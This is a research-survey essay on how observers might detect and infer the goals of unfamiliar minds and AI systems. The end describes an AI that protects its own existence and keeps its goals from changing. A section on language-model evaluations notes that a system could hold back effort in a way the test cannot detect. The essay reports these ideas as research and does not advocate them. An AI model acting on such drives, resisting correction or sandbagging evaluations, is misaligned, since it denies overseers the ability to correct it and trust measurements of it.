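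Rats don't always pass. As López, Soto and Bura (2016) note, some researchers have suggested that pressing becomes a habit after enough training and then continues even when the food has lost its value, though at least one later study disagrees. Rats can also fail because they have not discovered that the value has changed. In another experiment, rats that had learned to press for a new food while full did not press faster when hungry unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. So if a system carries on after its apparent goal has become worthless, it may never have had that goal, it may be acting from long habit, or it may not have discovered the change. Any of these could be true of a superintelligence, which might well leave routine work to run by itself.

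A gentler way to lower the value of a food is to let the rat eat its fill. Something similar might happen to an unfamiliar mind without our help, if it collected as much of something as it could use. But this version of the test is easier to pass by accident. The float valve in a water tank shuts off the supply when the tank is full, even if somebody filled it with a bucket. To show that the valve isn't responding to the water's value, we have to make the water worthless in some other way, such as by poisoning it, and see that the valve still fills the tank.

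The full devaluation test gives good evidence that a system's actions depend on what their outcomes are currently worth, but almost no evidence of how intelligent the system is. Even satellite navigation can pass it, because it works out a new route as soon as the driver changes the destination, before the car has moved.

### Creating

A system creates a goal, in the strict sense, when it adopts one that neither its surroundings nor its earlier goals explain. An observer would see the system begin to organise its behaviour around an outcome it had previously ignored, with nothing nearby to prompt the change.

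AI researchers have built programs that set their own goals. Colas and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call them "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". Such a program generates a description of a goal and a way to measure whether it has achieved it. It practises until it improves, then moves on to another goal. Some of these programs choose the goals on which they are improving fastest, which steers them away from goals they have already mastered and goals that are out of reach. One program acts in a simulated playroom and receives descriptions of what it has just done, such as growing an animal. It recombines the words into a goal nobody has described to it, such as growing a plant, and tries to achieve it.

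An earlier goal explains the program's goal of growing a plant. The designers built the program to look for new things to learn, and trying to grow a plant is one way to do that. Nobody asked it to grow a plant, so its surroundings do not fully explain the goal.

Existing tests of AI systems have the same difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects dozens of them, and many, such as the percentage of tasks a system completes, require the tester to know the goal. The survey also reproduces a five-level scale of goal complexity by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which only a system at the top level can generate its own goals without limit. A scale of volition by Chiappetta and Mahari, which runs from acting only when prompted to sustained, self-directed activity, is closer to what is needed here. A high score would show that no user had prompted the system, but the system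 could still be acting on an earlier goal.

A superintelligence that begins to build enormous telescopes may have come to value knowledge of the sky for its own sake, or it may be watching for threats to something it has valued all along. Either motive would explain why it builds telescopes and repairs any that break. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment that could in principle distinguish these motives. A mouse looking for cheese on ice changes direction when the ice changes, which might suggest that it cares where it stands. If the experimenter arranges for the cheese to turn up wherever the mouse stands, and the mouse knows this, it stops responding to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. To test the superintelligence in the same way, one would have to make it completely safe, convince it of this, and see whether it went on building telescopes.

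The experimenter has to know about the old goal to cut the new one off from it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out what the agent really values, the method may label a means to it as the final goal. The problem is worse with instrumental goals, such as energy or information, because they serve so many ends. If someone blocked one use of energy, the system would keep collecting it for the others, and the observer might conclude that it wanted energy for its own sake. The system might also keep collecting energy out of habit, like an overtrained rat. One could check this by blocking its usual method, since a habit would not lead it to find another.

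To judge whether a goal is new, it seems more useful to consider how far an older goal determines it than whether it serves an older goal. Hunger largely determines that a person will look for food, but curiosity leaves open whether they take up chess or study beetles. Any goal can be called a means to something vaguer, such as satisfaction, but this explains nothing unless it implies a condition under which the system would stop pursuing the goal. By a strict enough standard, people may never create goals either, since some evolved drive lies behind every hobby.

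### A radio nobody wanted

Something can also acquire a new function without any mind adopting a new goal. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an experiment in which a computer evolved electronic circuits. The circuits were built in real hardware, from ten transistors on a board and a grid of switches that the computer could set to connect them. The computer tried many settings, scored the circuit each one produced, and bred the next generation of settings from those that scored better.

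Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so he also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, picked up by the metal tracks on the circuit board. The signals were steady enough to pass as oscillation during the two thousandths of a second that the equipment sampled.

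Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the selection process produced a receiver because a receiver happened to score well. An engineer who found one of these circuits without knowing its history might reasonably but wrongly conclude that somebody had wanted to eavesdrop on the computers.

Natural selection has no experimenter to set a target. Bird and Layzell compare it to a tinkerer who uses whatever is to hand, often with no plan. They give the example of a bone that was part of the gill apparatus in fish, later propped up the jaw and, in land animals, came to carry sound to the inner ear. Someone who had only the fossils could easily interpret these changes as a series of new purposes. An observer can therefore be right that something suits a purpose well but wrong to infer that anyone intended it.

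A disturbance would reveal the limits of the circuit more easily than those of the process that made it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a nearby soldering iron, and they had no other way to keep oscillating. But if Layzell had run the selection again without the soldering iron, it could have found a different circuit that worked. Selection can overcome disturbances that stop the circuits it produces, just as designers can rebuild a thermostat that can't rebuild itself.

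### When the observer can only watch

Most of these tests require an intervention, and nobody can intervene around a distant star. Flint's test still works best there because accidents also disturb things. If meteorites keep damaging a structure and it keeps returning to the same form, an observer learns much the same as they would by damaging it themselves. But they cannot choose the disturbance, and they may wait a long time for one that would distinguish pursuing a goal from settling passively, as a ball does in a bowl. Accidents can also reveal a trade-off or a search for information, though without controlled changes it is hard to know what the system was responding to.

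The criterion of Kenton and colleagues works less well, because it assumes that the experimenter can intervene. They leave for later work the question of when one could identify agents by observation alone. Natural events rarely change only the effects of an action, and devaluation rarely happens in isolation either. A drought may make a crop not worth planting, but it also makes the soil too hard to plough, so a farmer who stops planting might have changed their mind or might be unable to continue. An observer who cannot isolate a goal from the other ends it might serve has little hope of showing that it is a final goal.

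Greater ability could make watching even less informative. A mind that plans well will foresee and prevent many disturbances, so observers will seldom see it recover from one. Its progress might look as smooth as that of a ball rolling with nothing in its way.

An observer who intervenes also needs some guess about the goal. The scientists in Lem's *Solaris* irradiated the ocean with X-rays, but they did not know which outcome, if any, this had made harder to reach or less worth reaching. When visitors then appeared on the station, the scientists could not tell whether they were a new means to an existing goal, a sign of a new goal, or simply the ocean's reaction to radiation.

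## Testing whether goals explain behaviour better than mechanism

The visitors on Lem's station could have been both something the ocean wanted and a reaction to radiation, because whatever a mind does is a physical process. Finding the mechanism behind an activity therefore doesn't settle whether the activity has a goal. An observer can instead compare how well descriptions with and without goals predict the activity, and several researchers have turned that comparison into a calculation.

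### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. One can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction may fail if the clock is exposed to extreme cold. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

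The intentional stance works on more than people. Dennett applies it to a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because taking it would cost a rook, and to a clam that stays shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. An electrician explained lightning to him as wanting the best way to the ground and sometimes getting tricked into a worse one. Dennett counts a system as a believer if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He holds that belief is objective, but that an observer can detect it only by testing how well the strategy works.

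Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a thought experiment that Dennett uses to test this view. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can follow Wall Street particle by particle. They predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance without treating any broker as wanting anything. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out the objection that whether somebody has beliefs would then depend on who is predicting them. People would be believers relative to us, since we need the intentional stance to predict them, but not relative to the Martians, who can do without it.

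Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A broker who wants to sell some shares can telephone, type or shout across the room, and the particles move differently in each case. The Martians could predict all three sequences and still not see what they have in common. Someone who knows what the broker wants can often tell at once which changes to the room would prevent the sale and which would only make the broker sell in another way, but the Martians would have to work through a huge number of cases to find out.

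Not every pattern one can define is useful. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett contrasts a centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both are abstract points, but only the centre of gravity helps predict anything.

Like the Martians, a superintelligence might predict what people will do, and even steer them, without ever representing them as having goals. Telling it what we want might not help, because it could treat the message as one more physical event that it had already predicted. But Dennett's Martians calculate effortlessly, and any real mind has limits. A mind that found particle-by-particle prediction demanding would have good reason to notice that people have goals, if only because this would make them easier to predict.

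Our position is the reverse, because nobody could predict a superintelligence particle by particle. The intentional stance may be the only one that works on it. That also makes it tempting to take the stance towards things that aren't minds, so an observer needs a way to tell when it helps.

### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers such a test. It leaves out the design stance and compares two kinds of description. A device is described by which output follows which input, with no mention of goals. An agent is described by a goal and the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for reaching that goal. Every system fits both kinds of description to some degree.

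Three of Dennett's examples show what makes a goal or a mechanism the better description. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the neural network that chooses moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even when it does not search ahead. Describing its mechanism would take a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

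Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as two families of hypotheses. For each possible device, the observer works out how probable it makes the observed moves, then averages over all the devices, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible beforehand. The observer does the same for each possible goal. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

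where *A* is the average for the agents and *D* is the average for the devices. The averaging prevents a family from winning just because it is large. Someone who can imagine a million goals will probably find one that fits any path, but that goal carries only a millionth of the weight. This answers the earlier worry that a sufficiently inventive observer could see purpose in a falling leaf.

The researchers tried the test on a triangle moving one square at a time through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on their list wanted to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted only to the square in front of them and to their own last move. That square could be a wall, be empty or hold one of the four balloons, and there were four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. Each situation allowed four responses, so there are over 200 trillion possible devices. Both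 families, agents and devices, allowed for some unexpected moves.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the likelihoods favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36, and the likelihoods favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. The indirect journey gave stronger evidence of a goal because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that only reacted to its surroundings would have been unlikely to get there.

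Two other runs show how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When the agents on the list had to keep the same goal throughout, the test favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. When they could occasionally switch goals, it favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. In the other run, the triangle followed the walls, and the test strongly favoured a device that turns when it meets a wall. The researchers find that convincing because the rule is so simple. However, the triangle might also be described as wanting to avoid walls, and the test did not include such an agent because the only goals on the list were balloons.

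The triangle also moved at random for 100 steps, and the test gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device. But giving each direction a one-in-four chance would have predicted its path better than either family did. The formula assumes that one of the two families is right, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other predicted the path even less accurately.

The observer must also decide how much weight to give each device. One option, similar to Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, is to halve a device's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. But some of these programs contain a goal and a procedure for planning how to reach it, so they behave exactly like agents. Because they count as devices, evidence can favour agents only up to a fixed limit, which depends on the length of the planning procedure. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting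 a program's running time as well as its length, since planning takes a lot of computation. They add that the weights could depend on the observer's computing power. The Martians, for whom computation takes no effort, would then have much less reason to prefer the agent.

### A worked example

The same reasoning can be done by hand in a simpler case. Suppose an object on a grid makes ten moves to the right in a straight line. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of 16 possible goal cells, only one of which lies far enough along the line to explain its path. If it is a device, it always moves in one of four fixed directions. The correct goal or direction gives each expected move a probability of 0.9, and the three other moves share the remaining 0.1 equally, which gives them about 0.033 each. The other goals and directions predict the path so badly that we can ignore them. The averages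 are then

agent: 1/16 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.022

device: 1/4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

The device is favoured 4 to 1 only because there are fewer directions than goals. Further moves to the right would not change these odds while the goal was still ahead, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

The object then meets a wall. It steps up, passes the wall and steps back down to its original line. We would expect this of an agent that wants to reach the goal cell, so each of the two steps has a probability of 0.9. For a device that always moves right, each is a mistake with a probability of about 0.033. Each step is therefore 27 times more probable for the agent, and the two together are 27 × 27 = 729 times more probable. Dividing 729 by the 4 to 1 odds in favour of the device gives odds of about 182 to 1 in favour of the agent. The observer learned far more from these two steps than from ten steps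 without an obstacle, which is why the perturbation tests of the last section are so useful.

These odds hold only if agents and devices were equally likely to begin with. If only one such object in a thousand were an agent, the chance that this one is an agent would be about 15 percent.

A better device would change the result. Suppose the list has eight devices instead of the four simple ones, and these also go round any wall they meet, four always turning left and four always turning right. One of these predicts the whole path as well as the agent does. It has an eighth of the weight and the correct goal has a sixteenth, so the device is again favoured 2 to 1. More walls of the same kind would not change this. The observer would need a wall with a shorter way round on the other side, because the agent would take the shorter way and the device would turn as it always does. An obstacle counts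 as evidence of a goal only if no simple mechanism on the list would have dealt with it in the same way.

### Scoring a system against a candidate goal

The agent-device test gives the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how goal-directed a system is, using a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising for an outcome, the more goal-directed the system is towards that outcome. The observer has to state this assumption as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the system is assumed to want it.

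Agents with the same goal can be more or less competent, so the method considers every level of success the system could achieve. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level on average. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it avoids building in assumptions that have nothing to do with the goal. The observer then finds which of these behaviours best predicts the system's choices and compares its predictions with pure guessing:

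score = average of [ln(probability the best model gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

For a system that makes several choices in a row, the scores for the separate choices are added together.

In the running example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80 percent. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from it also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident and does not distinguish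 seeking from avoiding.

These numbers are easier to interpret as likelihood ratios. With a score of 0.19, each choice typically multiplies the odds of the goal over chance by about 1.2, so 20 choices would typically favour the goal by about 47 to 1. For the perfect mouse, each choice doubles the odds, and 20 choices would favour the goal by about a million to 1.

This score compares the system with random behaviour, though, not with a mechanism. A toy mouse with a simple reflex to turn towards cheese would also score 0.69, even though a short description of its mechanism would predict its behaviour equally well. A high score therefore shows that a system reliably produces an outcome in the circumstances tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could look for the true goal by changing the circumstances and seeing which candidate goal still predicts the behaviour.

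The score also depends on the candidate goal. Suppose a mouse wants to be on the left and ignores the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for cheese, as an aimless mouse would, but 0.69 for being on the left. An observer who tested only for cheese would find no sign of a goal, even though the mouse was pursuing one perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals rather than proof that there are none.

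If the goal is unknown, the observer can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The class has to exclude goals about the actions themselves, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because more kinds of behaviour would now have succeeded. However, the score stayed high when the method searched over unknown goals, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area and so appeared to want only that part. When a goal is easy to achieve, behaviour therefore provides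 little evidence of it and can suggest a narrower goal instead.

Someone watching a project that takes a thousand years could in principle find evidence of a goal long before the project finished. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's outcome. This result holds only if the observer measures everything through which the project has its effect, which might be very hard to identify. As with most of the tests in the last section, someone also has to try out different behaviours in the system's environment, rather than only watch.

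### Tests on language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The instructions supply a candidate goal, and the experimenters control the environment, so these models are much easier to test than an unknown mind would be.

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

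(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model that performs no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its abilities are poor. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, its score is two thirds.

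The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, and ran each setting 30 times. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant text. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how it would perform on the whole task if it did every part as well as it had in those tests.

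Most of the models fell short of what they could do, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a worse tower than it could have. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others in the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it up to its full ability.

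These models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the most capable current systems. The distinction matters more here, because it implies that a mind could be far more capable than ours and still put little effort into a particular goal. The score would be difficult to apply to such a mind. The researchers assume that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one, so a system that held back equally on both would appear to be making full use of its abilities. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model might take few measurements because its training rewarded short answers, and it would then be pursuing a goal that the test did not measure.

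Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. They had it navigate grids to reach a goal square. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids of each kind, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. It chose an optimal move every time in open grids but only 67 percent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so it did not seem to be relying on accidental features of the layout.

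When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. An observer who saw only the runs with a useless key might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the goal they had given it.

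To find out how the model represented its surroundings, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to infer the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got about 70 percent of the squares right. It usually found the area around the goal but was less reliable about walls. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the map recovered by the probe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent would have been right on the recovered map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map. Some of these matches could be luck, since there are only four possible moves, and overall the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map.

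The researchers used a second probe to look for plans. Using the model's activity just after it had reasoned about the problem, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent using activity from before the reasoning. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better with the earlier activity, but it got the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. So the model's internal activity contained some information about its later moves, though not much. Altering the activity in a single layer of the network had no effect on the model's behaviour, and only much broader changes did. This is good evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in the form the probes recovered.

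### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve a mouse in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, seeking the black hole looks the same as moving at random. A stone that craves cheese but cannot move is likewise indistinguishable from one acting at random.

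These cases don't seem to count against a score meant only to measure evidence. In a grid without cheese, the mouse's movements provide no evidence of whether it wants cheese, so a score of 0 is correct. Putting cheese in the grid would be a way to find out.

Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. That assumption would not hold for a superintelligence that interacts with people, because each side would adjust to the other.

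Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that "wanting cheese" can mean wanting this piece, wanting any piece, or wanting not to be hungry. This ambiguity, which the next section discusses, matters here because measurement requires a precisely stated goal, and goals in nature are not precisely stated.

Looking inside the system may not avoid the problem. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a program to recognise from a language model's internal activity whether its training had given feedback on every word or only on a few. They hoped that sparse feedback would go with more far-sighted, goal-directed behaviour. The program could still tell the difference in models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. But it detected a kind of training, and calling that goal-directedness requires a further argument.

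Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its internal settings. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to mean that goals are not directly encoded, though they acknowledge that the classifier may have been at fault. Arghal and colleagues had more success by studying the activity of one network instead of comparing the settings of many. But the information they recovered was the location of the goal square, which a system can represent without having the goal of reaching it.

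Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They appeal to Dennett, who held that several intentional descriptions can be equally good if each makes successful predictions. Yet Dennett also called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". The disagreement seems to be about what "objective" requires. If it requires a score that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of candidate goals, Rajcic and Søgaard are right, because the same mouse scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for being on the left. But speed also depends on a choice, since a passenger can be sitting still relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once two people agree on what to measure speed against, there is one correct answer, and they can get it wrong.

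Similarly, an observer can still use a measure relative to stated candidate goals to show that one candidate predicts a system's behaviour better than another, or better than chance, and new behaviour can prove the observer wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use of the measures, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods only in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents, without first deciding what the goals are. This is sensible for AI systems that one can copy and run, but nobody could put an unknown superintelligence in a simulation.

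For an unknown mind, the main difficulty is that its real goal may not be on the list. An observer with enough obstacles to watch can add a great many strange goals to the list, as long as one of them is close to the truth. In the worked example, suppose the observer considers 1.6 million possible goals instead of 16, and still only one fits. The weight of that goal falls by a factor of 100,000, and the fixed-direction device becomes the more probable explanation again. But each wall the object gets round multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 729, so two more walls would put the agent ahead by nearly 1,000 to 1.

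## Inferring what an unfamiliar mind wants

An observer who is sure that an activity has a goal still has to work out what the goal is. People do this all the time. If a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs back, a passer-by might suppose that she has changed her mind about her destination, or that she stopped to post a letter and is now hurrying to her next errand. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from a case like this and describes such guesses mathematically.

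### Running a planner backwards

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its situation and actions, the reverse of planning, which produces actions from a goal and a situation. The observer needs to know the agent's surroundings, which moves are possible, and which goals the agent might have, with a starting probability for each goal. The observer works out how likely an agent with each goal would be to make the observed moves, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

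In the mazes that Baker and colleagues use, a step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs 1.41, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. The agent usually takes the cheapest route but sometimes makes a mistake. The chance that it takes a particular step is proportional to

e^(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that step)

where β measures how reliably it picks the best one.

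Suppose that goal A is four squares north of the agent, goal B is four squares east, and the first step must be north or east. An agent that wants to reach B but steps north will pay at least 5.41 in total instead of 4, and so will an agent that wants to reach A but steps east. If the agent steps north, the likelihood ratio in favour of A is therefore

e^(1.41β)

which is about 4 when β is 1 and about 17 when β is 2. When β is 0, the agent moves at random and the observer learns nothing.

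In three experiments, people watched animated agents in mazes and judged their goals, either along the way or in hindsight, or predicted what the agents would do next. Baker and colleagues report that the calculation predicted these judgements well, and that people could also allow for goals that changed or had subgoals. But the agents were simple, and the mazes had a few obvious places to go.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tackle a similar problem in AI. The observer starts with the agent's policy, which is a rule for what it does in every situation, and a model of how each action changes the situation. The result is a reward function, which gives a number for how good each situation is for the agent. A reward function fits the behaviour if

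total expected reward from the observed policy ≥ total expected reward from any other policy

Engineers can use the method to teach a machine by example. Lecture slides from McGill (2024) also suggest using it to study how bees forage and birds sing.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no other policy would earn more. Researchers therefore add a second requirement. IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another set of slides, notes that this requirement varies between studies. One option is to choose the reward function under which the observed policy earns more than any other policy by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir instead combine the evidence with prior knowledge to assign a probability to every reward function.

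Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. More observation can remove some of the rest. To find out exactly what Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse wants, an experimenter could swap its piece of cheese for another one, or feed it something else, and see whether it still goes to the cheese. If an agent always takes the best action for its goal, watching it in enough different environments will show which outcomes it prefers.

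### Telling wants from mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this makes the problem much worse. They use "planner" for whatever turns an agent's wants into its actions, including all its biases. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, any goal can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the goal and always does what the agent does.

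Suppose a mind can steer an asteroid to hit or miss a planet, and it makes the asteroid miss. There are at least two possible explanations for this choice.

| | Value of a miss | Value of a hit | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent protector | +1 | −1 | Takes the option it values most | Miss |
| Incompetent destroyer | −1 | +1 | Takes the option it values least | Miss |

A mind that wants to destroy planets but saves one is not so strange if it has acted only once, because it might simply have been wrong about which way to push the asteroid. After a hundred asteroids, an ordinary error is hard to believe, since the mind would have seen its failures and corrected them. But a planner that always picks the worst option for its own goal would also pick the worst way of correcting itself, so it would go on saving planets for ever.

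We cannot reject the destroyer as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the planner together. Reversing both takes very few extra instructions, so the two explanations are about equally simple, and which one is slightly shorter can depend on the programming language.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a mind's behaviour may even lead to one that nobody would accept, such as that the mind wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that at every moment it wants only to do exactly what it is doing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, such explanations are among the simplest that fit. They also conjecture that a sensible account of what somebody wants is longer, because it has to specify how that person goes wrong. For example, people will pay more or less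 for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer wants from behaviour despite centuries of trying.

Selection acts on behaviour, so evolution would not eliminate creatures merely because they always fail to get what they want. A creature that wants to starve but always chooses the worst way to do it behaves exactly like one that wants to live, so it eats just as well.

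Dennett's intentional stance avoids the problem by assuming that the agent is rational, which rules out the destroyer from the start. But that assumption misleads us when someone makes a mistake. A smoker who lights another cigarette may want to smoke, or may want to stop and be failing. We decide using what we know about addiction and what the smoker says, but we also have to decide how far to believe the smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points "normative assumptions". They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want even though the theorem applies to human observers too.

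We have no comparable stock of assumptions about a superintelligence. We know human biases because we have them, but a strange intelligence might make mistakes where no human would. An observer could assume that it makes hardly any, which in the maze means a high value of β. But the observer also has to work out how much effort each route takes, and may not know about every route. Suppose a hidden tunnel starts just north of the agent and leads straight to goal B. An agent that knows about the tunnel and wants to reach B will step north, and an observer who doesn't know about it will conclude that the agent is heading for A. The more competent the observer assumes the agent to be, the more confident the observer will be in this mistake, giving A odds over B of 4 to 1 if β is 1, but nearly 1,200 to 1 if β is 5.

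In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum extend their method to infer what an agent believes as well as what it wants. The extended method suits an observer looking down on a maze, who can see what is behind each wall and only has to work out what the agent thinks is there. An observer of a superintelligence would probably know less than the agent. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey other methods that allow for an observer with incomplete perception or an incomplete model, but these methods presumably help more when the observer has some idea of what is missing.

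The method also requires the observer to work out what a good planner would do to achieve each candidate goal. If the mind plans much better than people can, the observer will often get this wrong, even if the right goal is on the list and the map is perfect.

### What nearly every goal requires

An observer who cannot identify a mind's final goal may still be able to identify some of its instrumental goals, which it wants as means to the final one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless something counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, develops the idea without suggesting that a machine would feel driven. He points out that most people have a reason to fill in their tax returns, even though they have no drive to do it.

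Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. We can therefore infer very little about what a mind ultimately wants from its intelligence alone. But whatever it wants, it can usually achieve more if it still exists later, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has reason to acquire energy and matter, which let it build things and run more computers, and information, which improves its decisions. Bostrom adds that a mind would usually have reason to improve its technology and to keep its final goal from changing, since a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present one.

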